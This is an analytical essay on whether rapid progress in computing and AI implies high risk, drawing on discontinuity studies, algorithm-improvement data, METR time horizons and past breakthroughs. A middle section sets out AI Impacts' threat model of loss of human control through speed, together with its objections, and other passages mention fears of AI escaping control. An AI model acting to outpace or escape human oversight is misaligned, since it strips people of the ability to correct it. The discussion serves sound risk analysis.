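# Does fast progress in computing imply high risk?

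## What the claim says and the three ways to read it

A common argument about new technology is that because a field is advancing fast, what it produces will probably do serious harm. People have made this argument about computing for most of the field's history. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener observed that machines work far faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so a person may understand what a machine did only long after it has finished, when criticism is too late to do any good. He thought human understanding of machines should therefore grow in step with their performance.

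Today the argument is mostly about AI, and the worry is widespread. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September poll of 2,140 adults in the United States, 64% of respondents said that AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. "Too quickly" was the answer of 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The Los Angeles Times report on the poll, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), also describes fears that AI could escape human control. It adds that heads of AI companies have asked for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump objects that China would gain from one. The poll results don't show what respondents meant by "too quickly". Some may think that haste itself does damage. Others may think that something dangerous is coming and is now closer, which would need different evidence.

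### Terms

A capability is what a system or method can do, measured on some stated scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, adds that a capability holds "in specific conditions". For example, the strength of a chess program depends on the computer it runs on and the time it has to compute a move.

The rate of progress is how much a capability measure improves per unit of time, and it can be stated as a doubling time. Acceleration means that the rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. A measure that doubles every year goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. Its yearly gains get larger, but its doubling time stays the same, so its progress is fast and steady.

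A discontinuity is a single jump in a measure equal to many years of progress at the previous rate (how many years is a matter of convention). "Fast" and "sudden" are therefore separate properties. A measure that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years with no break in the trend. If a measure that doubles every ten years leaps eightfold in a single week, the leap equals thirty years of earlier progress, yet the total gain over the same five years is only about elevenfold. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the first case to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but you still would not want to ski down it. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years, with no jump, to go from being able to do 20% of human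 jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them.

Hazard, as statisticians use the word, is the chance per unit of time that a given harm happens, if it has not happened yet. (Bengio and colleagues use "hazard" for any event or activity that could cause harm, but answering questions about pace requires a rate.) Exposure is the number of people, machines or institutions the harm would reach. Risk is the probability of the harm over a stated period, weighted by the size of the harm.

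If the hazard is a constant *h* per year, the probability that the harm happens within *T* years is 1 − e^(−*hT*). A hazard of 1% a year gives about 9.5% over ten years. If the harm would cost each of a million exposed people $100, the expected loss is about $9.5 million. If exposure doubles and the hazard stays the same, the expected loss doubles. The rate of progress is not a term in this calculation, so it can affect risk only by changing the hazard, the exposure, the size of the harm, or the part of the period during which the hazard exists.

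### The premise in the middle

Written out, the inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The field is advancing fast.
2. Fields that advance fast produce dangerous technologies.
3. So this field will produce dangerous technologies.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The claim about the field's pace can be measured, and both sides of a debate often accept it. The argument depends mostly on the general claim about fast fields, and speakers tend to leave claims of that sort unsaid. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests had argued about the risks and effects of AI in long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. For 76% of the 1,943 conclusions they extracted, the supporting argument had at least one unstated premise. Guests stated about 91% of their factual claims outright but left about a third of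 their causal claims implicit. One would expect roughly the same pattern here, since "computing is advancing fast" is a factual claim and the step from there to danger is usually a causal one. The percentages deserve some caution, because the models inferred the unstated premises by assuming that each speaker meant to be coherent.

If speed *implied* harm in the strict sense, every fast field would produce something harmful. A few familiar technologies are enough to test that.

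| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Nuclear fission: less than seven years from discovery (1938) to the destruction of two cities (1945) | Computer chess: thirty years from a program's first tournament games against people (1967) to victory over the world champion (1997) |
| **Slow** | Leaded petrol: an additive from the 1920s that changed little while it poisoned people for decades | Mechanical clocks: centuries of small gains in accuracy |

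Computer chess shows that speed is not sufficient for harm, and leaded petrol shows that it is not necessary. How to classify a case is open to dispute, because "fast" is always a comparison. Chess programs look fast beside human players, whose best play improved far more slowly over the same decades. But each conclusion needs only one clear case to support it.

Even if there are technologies in all four cells, a weaker claim can still be true, that technologies from fast fields are more likely to be dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 technologies are dangerous, and that 6 of those 10 and 36 of the 90 harmless ones came from fast fields. Then 6 of the 42 technologies from fast fields are dangerous, about 14%, compared with 4 of the 58 from slow fields, about 7%. Someone who learns only that a technology comes from a fast field should raise the probability that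 it is dangerous from 10% to about 14%. That is a real difference, but it is far from certainty. With other counts the difference could vanish or reverse, and four well-chosen examples are not enough to determine which counts are right.

### Evidence, cause and arrival date

The middle premise of the probabilistic version can still mean three things, and each could be true while the other two are false.

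Speed as evidence is the claim that fast progress makes it more probable that a technology is dangerous. Speed need not cause the danger. Fields may move fast because they attract money and talent, which they attract by promising power over something. The invented counts above are an example of this kind of claim. Finding that dangerous technologies are equally common in fast and slow fields would refute it, provided the sample included the harmless technologies that nobody remembers. Even if the claim is true, the pace of a field may add nothing to what we learn from testing a system directly. Similarly, someone who has a car's crash-test results learns little more about its safety from how quickly the manufacturer's engineers have been improving their designs.

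Speed as cause is the claim that reaching the same capability faster makes the outcome worse. It implies that a world that gets a given system in two years is worse off than one that gets the identical system in twenty. The usual reason is that protective work takes time. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain capability rapidly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Policymakers therefore risk entrenching measures that do not work if they act early, or leaving the public unprotected if they wait. Faster progress would make that dilemma worse even if the systems were no more dangerous in themselves.

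The table of examples does not test the claim that speed causes harm. Leaded petrol was introduced slowly and did harm, but that doesn't show whether a faster or slower introduction would have poisoned fewer people. Evidence that the same capability does no more damage when it arrives faster would refute the claim. Since the same technology can't be introduced again at a different speed, this evidence has to come from comparisons between similar technologies and from formal models. The claim also needs a limited scope, because protective technologies advance too. If car makers had fitted seat belts ten years earlier, for example, fewer people would have died.

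Speed as arrival date is the claim that fast progress makes a capability already known to be dangerous arrive sooner. Pace affects only the timing, and the reasons for considering the capability dangerous are separate. *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has this structure. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.) It starts from the premise that some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, then adds that AI will speed up their development and widen access to them.

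Suppose that a system becomes dangerous at 64 times today's level on some measure. It reaches that level in six years if the measure doubles every year, and in three if it doubles every six months. If the hazard from then on is 1% a year, the probability of harm within the next ten years is about 4% in the slower case and 7% in the faster one. Over a century, the probabilities are about 61% and 62%. Earlier arrival therefore raises the near-term risk without making the technology itself more dangerous. Showing that the capability is not dangerous, or that the measured progress is not heading towards it, would refute a claim of this type. Someone who argues that the earlier date is worse because people will be less prepared by then is again treating speed as a cause of the risk, and needs evidence for that.

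Real disputes mix these claims. Koçak and colleagues compared the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. They traced the split to a few root questions, including whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Settling that question would also resolve four other disagreements between the two men. LeCun's optimism relies on gradual development, which gives people time to build countermeasures. That is a claim about cause, and it requires development to be slow as well as gradual, which the Everest image shows are different things. Yampolskiy argues that a permanent guarantee would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more. If he is right, the pace of progress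 affects only when that failure arrives.

### The argument from loss of control

The fullest statement of speed as cause is probably AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, which Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote in 2024. It has four steps:

1. Advances in AI may produce very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster changes leave people less meaningful control over what happens, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
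3. Events could become so fast that human involvement is negligible.
4. If people are not continuously involved in choosing the future, the future will probably be bad by human standards.

Control here includes ordinary safety work: noticing a problem while it is small, preparing for one before it appears, and understanding a situation before choosing a response. The paper compares it to a car's stopping distance, which includes both the braking distance and the distance the car travels before the driver reacts. Even perfect brakes would not shorten the distance traveled before the driver reacts.

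"Speed" means four different things in this argument. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace. Developers may produce new AI systems faster than earlier engineers produced technologies of similar importance. AI may generate new weapons and other inventions faster than before. And technological change may alter society faster than it used to. Only the second is a rate of progress in computing. Trading programs could act too fast for any human to follow in real time even if the field had barely progressed in twenty years. Wiener's warning was largely about machines that act too fast for people to follow. Someone who cites a short doubling time to support the argument has therefore shown only one kind of speed, and still has to connect it to the other three.

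AI Impacts also lists objections to different steps of the argument. One is that it is unclear whether AI will accelerate progress much more than other classes of technology do. Another is that it is unclear whether deliberate steering has had much to do with the survival of civilisation. If it hasn't, losing it would do less harm than the argument assumes. This objection is stronger against predictions of extinction than against predictions of smaller harms, since finding and fixing faults plainly does much to keep aircraft and medicines safe. Another objection is that the burden of proof should be high for an event as rare as the destruction of humanity, but this too does not rule out lesser catastrophes.

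A more damaging reply is that AI will probably also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a shorter list from AI Impacts, includes the same objection, that the pace at which humans can take part is not fixed. A faster car travels no further before its driver reacts if the driver's reactions have quickened in proportion. Nothing guarantees that detection and response will keep pace with progress, but the argument works only if they fall behind, and the rate of progress alone cannot show that they do.

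The last objection matters most for the inference from speed to danger. AI Impacts notes that the same reasoning would justify worry about many technologies and may not help distinguish the dangerous ones. Computer chess, mobile phones and cheap data storage all improved quickly and changed things before anyone had thought hard about the changes. AI Impacts raises a similar objection to the argument that large impacts bring large risks. Ceasing to produce electricity would also have an enormous impact, but nobody treats electricity producers as a threat to human survival.

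The objection does not prove the argument false. A defender can answer that most fast technologies never came near the third step, the point at which human involvement becomes negligible, and that AI might. But then the dangerous cases would be those in which events move faster than people can respond. Identifying them requires measuring both the pace of events and the time people need to respond, and a doubling time gives at most the pace.

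## How speed and suddenness are measured

Speed is easier to measure than suddenness, since two dated measurements of a capability are enough to calculate a doubling time. Measuring suddenness also requires estimating what would have happened if the old trend had continued, and people who accept the same data can disagree about that. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts made such estimates for several dozen trends, hoping to learn how surprising it would be if AI jumped ahead of its own trend.

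### Counting years of progress

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. They then worked through cases for which they could find data, in four steps:

1. Choose a measure. For the cotton gin, this could be the amount of cotton one worker cleans in a day, or the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth.
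2. Fit the earlier trend. At each point in the data, decide whether progress so far looks more like a straight line or an exponential curve, and over what period, then take the average rate for that period.
3. Divide the latest gain by that rate. The result is the number of years the gain would have taken at the old pace. Subtract the years that actually passed.
4. Call the jump moderate if it comes to more than ten years and large if it comes to more than a hundred. Call it "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly breaks from it, which is a matter of judgment.

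Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 units five years ago, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. Because this method subtracts elapsed time, a measure that stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress overnight shows no discontinuity, even though the change is sudden.

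Many measures in computing grow exponentially, so their gains have to be counted in doublings. If a measure had been doubling every *D* years and then grows by a factor of *G* over *t* years, the jump is worth *D* × log₂(*G*) − *t* years. With a doubling time of two years, an overnight eightfold gain is three doublings, worth six years. A 64-fold gain is six doublings, worth twelve. The same gains count for much more in a slow field and much less in a fast one:

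| Doubling time | Overnight eightfold gain | Overnight 64-fold gain | Overnight gain needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 60 years | 120 years | 1.4-fold |
| 2 years | 6 years | 12 years | 32-fold |
| 4 months | 1 year | 2 years | about a billionfold |

By this standard, a very fast field can hardly have discontinuities. That is reasonable for forecasting, because a forecaster who expected an eightfold gain within the year is not badly wrong if it comes tonight. But someone who has to defend against the new capability faces the same eightfold gain in every row of the table. So a fast field with few discontinuities may still produce large advances that leave people little time to prepare.

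### Ten large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 trends, although Grace's summary and the project's main page give the number as 38. Ten events each advanced at least one measure by more than a century of earlier progress and broke clearly from the trend. The sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

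| Event | Measure | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
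| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

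Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust jumps. Five were clear breaks equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress, and in the other 48 the earlier trend was too uncertain for the break to be remarkable.

None of the ten is an advance in computing. The telegraph cables come closest, but they only carried messages. AI Impacts examined just two trends in AI, which Grace says is not many. One was the ratings of the best chess programs, which rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that Grace found a point in 2008 eye-catching because it was four years ahead of the trend. The other was the share of images that programs labelled wrongly in the ImageNet contest. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012 and turned much of the field towards deep learning, was only a few years ahead of that trend, which was two years long.

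Her data also include a case in which steady progress produced a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. But aeroplanes could not compete on the Atlantic crossing until they could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping. By 1919, when one managed it, aeroplanes had become so much faster that the record speed for the crossing rose about fourfold at once. Someone who followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted this jump, which would have seemed sudden from the crossing record alone. The faster a technology improves while it is still below such a threshold, the bigger the jump in the record when it crosses the threshold.

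Jumps also tended to come with changes in growth rate. In 15 of the 38 trends, the growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the discovery of YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

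### What the count of jumps depends on

The choice of measure can create or remove a jump. In energy per weight, nuclear weapons made thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate all at once, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost of a given explosion. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Measures of single product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Such features are often not what anyone is mainly trying to improve. The Paris Gun broke the altitude record, but Germany's aim was to frighten Parisians, and the gun was inaccurate, carried a small payload and soon wore out its barrels.

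The shape of the fitted curve can matter even more. In Grace's rounded figures, the power of explosives relative to TNT went from 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, then to 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons. If the earlier progress was exponential, it doubled every 500 years, and the jump equals about 5,600 years of progress at that rate. If it was linear, the jump equals about three million years. The *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbola that fits the earlier growth of warships. Nuclear weapons look sudden on any reasonable curve, so the choice of curve matters less for the largest jumps than for the rest.

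Selection is a more serious problem for estimating a base rate. AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 32% of the trends it studied, but the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to have jumps, so they offer the figure only as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Grace also expects errors in the details, though she would be surprised if better data added or removed more than three of the ten events. The study is good evidence that very large jumps happen, but poor evidence of how often they happen in computing.

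### How fast algorithms improve

Finished systems such as chess programs improve through both better hardware and better methods. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, looked only at the methods. They searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and grouped the algorithms they found into 113 families, each containing algorithms that give exact solutions to one problem, such as sorting a list. An algorithm counted as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier algorithms. For example, a method that needs *n*² steps takes a trillion steps to process a million items, while one that needs *n* log₂ *n* steps takes about 20 million.

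The gain therefore depends on the size of the problem. The doubling times here follow from the yearly rates:

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Doubling time | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 12 years | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 5 years | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 2.8 years | 43% |

Rates of improvement vary enormously around the medians. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, which means doubling at least every three and a half months. In most of that 14%, someone replaced a method whose number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem with one whose number of steps grows far more slowly. One example is the problem of building the search tree that finds items in the fewest steps. The obvious method takes exponential time.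 In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method that takes time proportional to the cube of the problem's size, and in the same year Hu and Tucker published one that takes close to linear time, which no exact method has beaten since.

Algorithms are advancing fast for some problems and not for others, so one well-chosen case proves little. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded gains from processor speed "in many areas". Sherry and Thompson point out that the data behind this claim came only from linear solvers. Better algorithms and better hardware seem to have contributed roughly equally to progress in two other well-studied areas. One is mixed-integer optimisation, which covers scheduling and routing problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. The other is SAT solvers, programs that look for values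 that make a logical formula true. For language models, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from five to fourteen months.

Algorithms also improve less smoothly than hardware. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, brought fairly steady gains, while Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms go through long pauses and then large steps. One algorithm in their data, for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, is a million times better than brute force on a list of a million items. At the median rate of 15% a year, that gain would take about 99 years. AI Impacts' method could not have detected it, because it needs at least two earlier points to define a trend, and the average algorithm family has had only 1.44 improvements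 since its first algorithm. Computing is therefore missing from the list of ten partly because some histories are too short to test.

These rates leave out approximate methods, on which much of modern computing relies. They also exclude fixed factors in the number of steps, which can be so large that an algorithm with an excellent growth rate is useless in practice. For that reason, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd method for multiplying matrices. Such cases seem to be exceptions, since including the fixed factors made almost no difference in the 65% of algorithm families for which they could reconstruct the actual number of steps.

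### AI on three scales

The best-known measure of pace in AI is the time horizon, introduced in 2025 by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR records how long people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how each model's chance of success changes as the tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length is measured in human working time, so a horizon of two hours does not mean that the model runs for two hours.

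The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports the horizons of four models in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 had 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 had 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had 12 hours. The horizon doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about every three months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, so progress seems to have accelerated.

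The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true value is 5 hours, the latest doubling took eight months and progress slowed down. If it is 66 hours, each doubling took about six weeks. The top of the interval is 13 times the bottom, an increase that would take about fifteen months at one doubling every four months. David Rein of METR wrote that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

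The noise comes from a shortage of hard tasks. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. METR (2026) had already moved to a larger set in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, mostly getting values within the old margins of error. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. The most recent readings are therefore the least reliable, though they are the ones people most want for judging whether progress is speeding up. METR also warns on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its readings, that it may skip some models entirely.

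Nathan Witkin's more basic complaint, in *Against the METR graph*, is that the tasks are too unlike real work. A program can score every task, none involves other autonomous agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences. Witkin also considers the people who supplied the human completion times a small and biased sample. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will soon replace human workers. That seems too strong if the question is only whether models are improving, because a fixed set of artificial tasks can still detect improvement. His criticism is more serious for anyone who takes "12 hours" to describe what a model could do in an office.

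The newest results partly support this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's evaluations for November 2026, which include longer and more open-ended tasks, and warned that the capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error most easily on problems whose answers a computer can check. If so, the time horizon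 on checkable tasks overstates the pace of AI progress in general.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar case from data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Agents that fail more than half of such tasks are far below a 12-hour horizon, although their success rate doubled in seven months. Naam argues that the tasks agents can do with 80% reliability lengthened much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Someone who uses the chart to predict when a dangerous capability will arrive could therefore be wrong about both how capable agents are now and how fast they are improving.

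The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so it depends less on any single test. Its units are arbitrary, like those of chess ratings. A score of 160 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 80, so the index has a yearly gain in points but no meaningful doubling time. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering, 167 to 164. A combined score can rise quickly because of one field while another lags.

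A change of pace can still show up on such an index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

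ARC-AGI-3 is a third scale, and on it the testing conditions made a bigger difference than many new models do. The benchmark, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar game-like environments in which a system has to explore, work out the rules and plan its actions. On the day of its launch in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember from one step to the next. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the Standard harness let the model keep notes of its own choosing. The Provider Adapter also preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that it could continue.

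OpenAI used the higher score in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and wrote that the model "saturates" the benchmark. The 99.9% is better evidence of what a user with the best available software could get out of the model. But measuring a rate of progress requires keeping the harness the same, or better memory management will look like a better model. The higher score also leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the ARC Prize organisers' caution that saturating the benchmark does not prove general intelligence, because its closed, predictable puzzles lack the complexity of the real world.

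### From scores to harm

None of these scales measures danger. For example, the first transatlantic telegraph was a jump four times as large, in years of progress, as the first intercontinental missile. Testing whether a higher score makes harm more likely or more severe requires a different kind of experiment.

In a randomized trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues assigned 153 laboratory novices to attempt a series of biology tasks with or without help from AI models of mid-2025. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those without it. AI help did not raise the completion rate even though time horizons had grown more than fourfold between o1 and GPT-5, in the eight months to August 2025. One possible reason is that METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks, and a model that writes good code may not be much help to a beginner at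 a laboratory bench.

The result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because only about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the effect of AI help runs from nine percentage points worse to six points better, and six points better would nearly double the success rate. The trial also does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who makes fewer beginner's mistakes and may need advice on only one difficult step. It tested models from mid-2025, and we can't infer from newer models' scores how the same novices would do with one of them.

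## What followed earlier sudden breakthroughs in computing

The history of computing allows a rough test of whether speed is evidence of danger. If sudden advances tend to be dangerous, then advances chosen only for their suddenness should have caused a good deal of harm. They have to be chosen before their effects are examined, because anyone who starts from famous disasters is bound to find harm.

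In each of the six advances below, a new method ran at least ten times faster than the old one, cut errors by at least a third, or did something experts had expected to take another decade, on a test that other researchers already cared about. This standard is looser than AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, which AlexNet fails. The list is still hand-picked from advances that became famous, and others would qualify. It also leaves out cipher-breaking methods, which are designed to defeat a protection, and this makes the record look safer.

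| Advance | Size of the jump | Clearest harm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Fourier transform, 1965 | About 100 times faster on 1,000 data points | Use in military radar and sonar, with no separable toll | Unclear |
| Karmarkar's method, 1984 | From no gain to 136 times faster, depending on the problem | None known | |
| Chaff, 2001 | 10 to 100 times faster on hard problems | None known | |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors down from 25.8% to 16.4% | Face recognition in repression and wrongful arrests | 7 to 8 years |
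| AlphaGo, 2016 | 494 wins in 495 games against other programs | Cheating at Go | 4 years |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Typical error about a third of the next-best method's | None known | |

### Three faster methods

A Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into the frequencies that make it up. Computing one directly takes about *N*² steps for *N* data points. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a method that takes about *N* log₂ *N* steps, by splitting the signal into shorter ones, transforming those and combining the results. Cooley (1987), in *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm*, put the gain at about 100-fold for 1,000 points and 12,800-fold for 512,000. (The second figure looks conservative, since *N* divided by log₂ *N* is about 27,000.) If computers double in speed every two years, hardware improvements alone would have taken 13 years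 to match the smaller gain and 27 years to match the larger.

The fast Fourier transform gave users a sudden gain, but the idea goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. By Cooley's account, people published and used versions of it for 150 years without thinking it especially important. Then electronic computers arrived, along with devices that could turn a voltage into hundreds of thousands of numbers a second, and there was far more data to transform. The astronomer Pierre Connes had built an instrument that produced records of up to 512,000 points, and his wife Janine could now plan to compute their spectra. At MIT, Thomas Stockham used the method to clean up old Caruso recordings and remove the violins from the background.

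ETHW's *James W. Cooley* lists medical diagnosis, seismology, radar and sonar among the later uses of digital signal processing. Radar and sonar help to aim weapons, so the method has very probably contributed to deaths. Nobody can say how many, or how many of those people would have died anyway if the older analogue equipment had been used.

Narendra Karmarkar's advance was in linear programming, which finds the cheapest or most profitable plan within a set of limits, such as the capacity of a refinery. The standard procedure, George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947, treats the possible plans as a many-sided solid and moves along its edges from corner to corner. Karmarkar's method moves through the interior instead. Gleick (1984) reported in the New York Times that testers at Bell Labs had found the new method many times faster, but that Dantzig warned that not all the results were in. *Karmarkar's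 Linear Programming Algorithm* attributes much of the excitement in the press to reports of a 50-fold gain on large problems.

AT&T's own timings support Dantzig's caution. In *The AT&T KORBX System*, Cheng, Houck and colleagues compared KORBX, the company's commercial version, with a well-known simplex program on 33 problems. On a single processor, the median gain was 3.4-fold over the 31 problems that both programs solved. KORBX was slightly slower on one problem and 136 times faster on another, and the biggest gains came mostly on the larger problems. Part of the advantage may have come from the machine, whose vector hardware could speed up suitable code as much as fourfold but did little for the simplex program. One airline found KORBX about 20 times faster than its existing software, but starting that software from a good guess could make it at least six times faster, which would reduce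 KORBX's advantage to roughly threefold.

The larger change came gradually afterwards. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) calls AT&T's attempt to sell the method largely unsuccessful but credits Karmarkar with reviving interest in linear programming, including the simplex method he had meant to replace. Between 1988 and 2004, better algorithms made one leading program about 3,300 times faster, and better computers made it another 1,600 times faster. The algorithmic gain alone doubled the program's speed about every 16 months for 16 years, in a subject many people had considered finished. Linear programming is therefore evidence against inferring high risk from fast progress, whether that progress is sudden or steady.

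The SAT solver Chaff tries out values for the variables in a logical formula. Earlier solvers spent most of their time checking what each guess implied for every part of the formula it affected. Chaff watches only two entries in each part and rechecks the part only when one of them becomes false. It also guesses first at variables involved in recent failures. In *Chaff*, Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues reported a gain of one to two orders of magnitude on difficult problems and little or none on easy ones. Chaff solved all 100 problems in one set from checking microprocessor designs in under 1,000 seconds, whereas a rival had failed on 32 of the first 41 when the team stopped its run.

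Engineers now use such solvers to find faults in chips and software before customers do. The same ability helps attackers. In *AEG: Automatic Exploit Generation* (2011), Avgerinos and colleagues used a tool built on a related kind of solver to produce 16 working attacks on 14 open-source programs. This research, published ten years after Chaff, shows how a method that looks like pure logic could plausibly lead to harm, though it does not show that a criminal hurt anyone with the technique.

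### Three learning systems

AlexNet looks less sudden when compared with the ImageNet contest results from the years before and after it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the winning error rate as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the best result before AlexNet as 25.8%. AlexNet therefore cut the error rate by 36% in a year, and the rate fell by an average of 36% a year over the next two years. 2012 seems to have been the first year of a faster trend. AlexNet stood out because every other team that year still mislabelled at least a quarter of the images (AI Impacts, *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*). By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning.

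Harm is easier to find after AlexNet than after any of the three faster methods. Within two years, computer-vision researchers had applied deep networks to faces, and governments and police forces bought the resulting systems. In April 2019 the New York Times reported that Chinese authorities were using face recognition to track Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority. In January 2020, police in Detroit held Robert Williams for about 30 hours after software wrongly matched his photograph to a shoplifter in a video. Face recognition existed long before AlexNet appeared in 2012, but deep learning made it accurate enough to use on a large scale.

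Computer vision is linked to surveillance in more than a few cases. According to Nature Asia's summary of their study in *Nature*, Kalluri, Agnew, Cheng and colleagues (2025) examined more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. In a random subset of 100, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about humans. This is not in itself harmful, since a program that measures tumours also does it. The percentages also do not show how the field would have looked if error rates had fallen slowly.

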